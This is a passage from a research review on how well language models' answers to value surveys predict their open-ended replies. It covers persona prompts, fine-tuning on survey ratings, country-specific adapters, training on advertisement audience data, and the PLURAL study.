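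The last column has a pattern, although Song and colleagues describe the changes in the replies as incoherent. Within each pair of opposite personas, one figure is positive and the other negative, and for gender, politics and education the two are nearly the same size. Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so if a model's replies moved the same way for both personas, the movement would match one group and be the reverse of the other, which fits the figures. Adding any persona may therefore have pushed the replies towards the values of women, left-wing people and graduates, but the team did not test this.

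Relative to the spread among the ten values, the average change was 0.37 in the model's replies and 0.67 in the long questionnaire, while real groups differ by only 0.20. Here too, a change in the replies did not indicate that the model was following people's values faithfully.

These personas gave only a demographic label, and a survey-grounded profile might do better. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with 24 models, but used the models' own values. Each model chose between pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then decided what to do in 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers then put each model's ranking into its system message and ran the dilemmas again. A few models' decisions moved closer to their rankings, but many models' decisions moved further away, including those of every Claude model.

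Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of prompt improved alignment by about 23% with three values and about 4% with six. A model given a profile made from dozens of survey answers has to weigh many more values.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask. When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, and excluded those answers, the rankings matched the models' decisions much better. For the largest Llama 3.1, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Part of the mismatch in forced-choice studies may come from making models choose when they have little preference. When the models could also give these answers to the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero.

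### The same link in people

A weak connection in models would mean little if people's questionnaire answers were just as weakly related to the replies they like. Song and colleagues checked this with 559 of the people who had rated the *Value Portrait* replies. These people had given 24,320 ratings and had also filled in the short value questionnaire. The team divided them into five groups, used four to work out which replies went with which values, and tested the links on the fifth.

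People identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire profile. The effect was reliable (p = 0.001) but very small. Ratings were 0.116 points higher on a six-point scale for each one-unit improvement in the match. The partial correlation was 0.060 for values and 0.034 for personality, so the match on values accounted for about 0.36% of the remaining variation in ratings.

The analysis compares replies to the same request, rated by the same person, after removing the effect of each reply's general popularity. A developer needs the same comparison when choosing the preferred reply in a preference pair. A correlation of 0.060 gives 53% correct guesses, using the rough conversion that turned a correlation of 0.2 into 60% for the obedient mother's choice. The real figure could be higher, because the links between replies and values contain errors and a 21-item questionnaire has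 only two or three items per value. However, participants rated how much a reply resembled their own thinking, which differs from what they would want an assistant to tell them.

Individual ratings are noisy, but when Song and colleagues averaged people's ratings of each reply, replies linked to the same value received similar scores. The value explained 8.4% of the variation in these averages, compared with 2.3% expected if scores were unrelated to value. It explained 2.2% of the variation in the models' probabilities for the same replies. The researchers warn against comparing the human and model figures directly, because rating a reply is not the same as being likely to write it.

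### Training a model to rate a value low

Training on survey answers changes a model's parameters, which prompting does not, so it might have a wider effect. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 statements about the ten Schwartz values, for example that having the autonomy to question information is essential for personal growth. They combined the statements with differently worded instructions to make 16,000 survey questions, and recorded how three models rated them from 1 to 6.

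Then they chose one value, changed all its ratings to 1, left the other ratings as they were and trained the model with SFT to reproduce the full set. They repeated this for each value. A control model received the same training with no ratings changed. On statements they had held back, ratings of the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings of the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6.

One test outside the survey used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. The more weight a model gives security, the more likely it should be to side with the poster. GPT-4o labelled each post with a value and the verdict that value supports. Two people checked 290 of the labels and mostly found them reasonable.

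The score is a weighted sum of the changes in the probabilities of the three possible verdicts. The weight is +1 for the verdict expected from a model that cares less about the value, −1 for the opposite verdict and +0.5 for the remaining one. For example, if blaming the poster has a weight of +1 and its probability rises from 30% to 40%, while the probability of siding with them falls from 60% to 50%, the score is 20%.

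| Value rated low in training | Falcon 3 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Average, weighted by number of posts | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

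Training on only numbers changed the models' moral judgments, usually in the expected direction. But the averages hide large differences. Security accounts for more than half of Qwen's 18.5%, and without it the average would be 9.5%, close to Llama's.

Conformity moved the wrong way in all three models, even though training had lowered its survey ratings. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the statements was the cause. About three quarters of the conformity statements used words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", which describe restraint, while statements on most other values more often described action. When GPT-4o rewrote the conformity statements in terms of action, the gains became positive in all three models (3.6%, 2.8% and 2.0%). Rewriting statements on other values in terms of restraint had the reverse effect. For example, Qwen's gain for universalism, which covers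 concern for all people and for nature, fell from 14.6% to −11.8%.

Training a model on survey ratings of obedience, a form of conformity, might change the model's ratings but not its advice to parents. Survey questions are worded for interviews, and Nie and colleagues' rewrites suggest that the same rating can push a model's judgments in opposite directions depending on how the statement expresses the value.

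They also trained the models with DPO, using pairs of statements for and against each value. The average changes were 1.1%, −3.6% and 0.3%, far below the gains from SFT. In a second test, the models played text adventures that reward points. Lowering the value of achievement cut all three models' scores, while lowering the value of power had mixed effects.

The experimenters set all the ratings in this experiment to 1 instead of collecting them from respondents. This is a sharper signal than any population would provide, because real people disagree and few rate a basic value at the bottom of the scale. Raising a value to 6 had much weaker effects, partly because the models already rated most values highly. The results therefore show whether a change in values made through the survey format can carry over to other tasks, but not what effect a real respondent's answers would have. The other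 tasks also had fixed options, either three verdicts or a list of moves, and Nie and colleagues leave open-ended advice to later work.

### Training on a country's answers

Earlier, *CultureLLM* (2024) introduced a method for fine-tuning one model per culture on real survey answers. The method takes a sample of World Values Survey questions with each culture's typical answers and rewords the questions to produce more examples. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, used it to train adapters for ten cultures, including Korean, Turkish and Arabic, and tested whether each adapter was best at judging its own culture's texts. The adapters classified 68,607 texts in several languages as offensive or not.

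Adilazuarda and colleagues measure distinctness by dividing the matching adapter's score by the best score any adapter gets on the same texts, then averaging over the ten cultures. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the best adapter scores 40, Korean contributes 0.75. With survey data alone, adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 0.76. The matching adapter was seldom the best, and every adapter improved on the Spanish texts. The researchers conclude that survey training makes cultures more alike in the model.

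The measure does not quite support that conclusion. Ten identical adapters would tie for best on any set of texts, so their average would be a perfect 1. A score of 0.76 means that the adapters did differ, but that training on a culture's survey answers gave no particular advantage with that culture's texts. That is still a problem for a developer who wants a Turkish model to serve Turkish users.

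Combining the survey data with NormAd, a collection of everyday situations with the norms of different countries, raised Llama's average from 0.76 to 0.89 and its score on the offensiveness task from 29.6 to 40.9. For Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, the average rose by only 0.02 and scores on the task hardly changed. Adding Wikipedia articles as well as NormAd lowered distinctness for all three models, to or below the level of survey data alone. Everyday situations appear to be more useful than a larger amount of cultural text, though the evidence comes mostly from Llama.

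Survey training also changed scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The Llama assistant scored 45.4 before survey training and between 40.1 and 46.1 with the ten adapters. The version without assistant training began at 35.1 and ranged from 19.7 with Turkish answers to 48.7 with Bengali ones. Some of this variation has little to do with knowledge, because Adilazuarda and colleagues had the models write their answers freely, and many answers were unusable. The same Llama assistant scored 63% when Agarwal and colleagues tested it, and PLURAL training did not change that score.

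Training on single letters has a similar side effect. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to match how Americans' answers to Pew survey questions were distributed. On new questions, the model's distance from the real distributions fell from an average of 0.22 to 0.13. But its MMLU scores fell on nearly all the subjects Jo showed, perhaps because the training had changed how it used the letters A to D.

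Jo also had the model write 100 replies to each of eight open questions, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare. The replies showed no noticeable difference from those of the untrained model. Eight questions and an informal reading are weak evidence, and a larger model might behave differently. But when Jo trained a second model on short written answers from the game show *Family Feud*, its replies became shorter and its jokes often stopped before the punchline. The form of the training answers seems to determine which part of a model's behaviour changes.

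### Learning from what people do

If survey answers transfer badly because they are only words, developers could train models on people's actions instead. In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built 50 million training examples from about 1.5 million advertisements in Meta's public library, which lists the ages, genders and US states of the people who saw each one. A model learns, for instance, to predict which age group an advertisement appealed to most, or to rewrite it for another group.

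Pairs of regions that responded to similar advertisements also tended to give similar answers to Pew surveys, with a correlation of 0.87. For pairs of age and gender groups, the correlation was 0.65. Training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the advertisements raised its match with Americans' survey answers from 84.3 to 89.4 out of 100, and training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 raised its score from 79.9 to 81.4.

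Unlike the rest of the evidence here, these results come from a model trained on behaviour and tested mostly on survey answers, so they leave open whether the model would give a user better advice. The behavioural data are also indirect. Bhattacharyya and colleagues corrected the audience figures for the size of each group, but advertisers also choose whom to target, so the data partly reflect marketers' beliefs about Texans or young women. Like the data used to train the country adapters, they describe groups rather than individuals.

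### Why PLURAL's advice changed

In PLURAL, survey-based training moved Llama's open-ended advice 27.7% closer to India's GLOBE profile, and Indian and Japanese evaluators noticed the difference. PLURAL differs in several ways from the experiments in which models' survey answers did not match their replies.

The form of the training text probably matters most. Agarwal and colleagues trained their model on dilemmas with full replies and tested it on dilemmas, so the training could teach the behaviour that the test measured, whereas Jo's model was trained to choose a letter. The DPO experiments fit this explanation too, since the method did little for Nie and colleagues with short statements but worked for PLURAL with complete advice. Adilazuarda and colleagues' gains from NormAd also support it. Form cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the PersonaHub pairs came from the same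 two-step method and reduced the error by only 7%.

Training can also change a model's replies where a short prompt may not. Song and colleagues' personas and Mahajan and colleagues' rankings were prompts, and in PLURAL's own tests, prompts that named the country or listed its scores did little. Song and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after assistant training. The training changed the values in the replies in much the same way in each pair (an average similarity of 0.78), but those changes were unrelated to the changes in the same models' questionnaire answers (−0.10). Training can therefore change the values in replies, but a questionnaire is a poor way to find out how.

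PLURAL's test may also have helped the learned values appear, because it told the model to give a decision. Many of Mahajan and colleagues' models avoided a decision when they could. Real users rarely tell an assistant to choose, and one that is free to set out both sides of an Indian family's quarrel may show much less of what it learned from Indian respondents.

A language model also judged the replies. Contreras found that on one trait, responsiveness, models' descriptions of themselves agreed much better with the ratings of model judges (0.53) than with those of people (0.18). A model judge may pick up qualities that human readers don't see. PLURAL also used human evaluators, which makes it unlikely that its gains consist entirely of such qualities, although the evaluators saw only dilemmas on which the judge had found the largest differences.

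The rest of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. PLURAL's target is a national average, while Song and colleagues asked whether replies change in the right direction for a given kind of person, and Adilazuarda and colleagues asked whether each culture's model suits that culture best. PLURAL's results agree with theirs on the closest comparable measure, because the five country models kept only about 18% of the differences between the countries.

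Averaging also makes weak links look strong, as it did in Song and colleagues' human ratings. A country model trained on 18,000 pairs and scored on 900 replies can benefit from a weak link even if that link would hardly help one user with one question.
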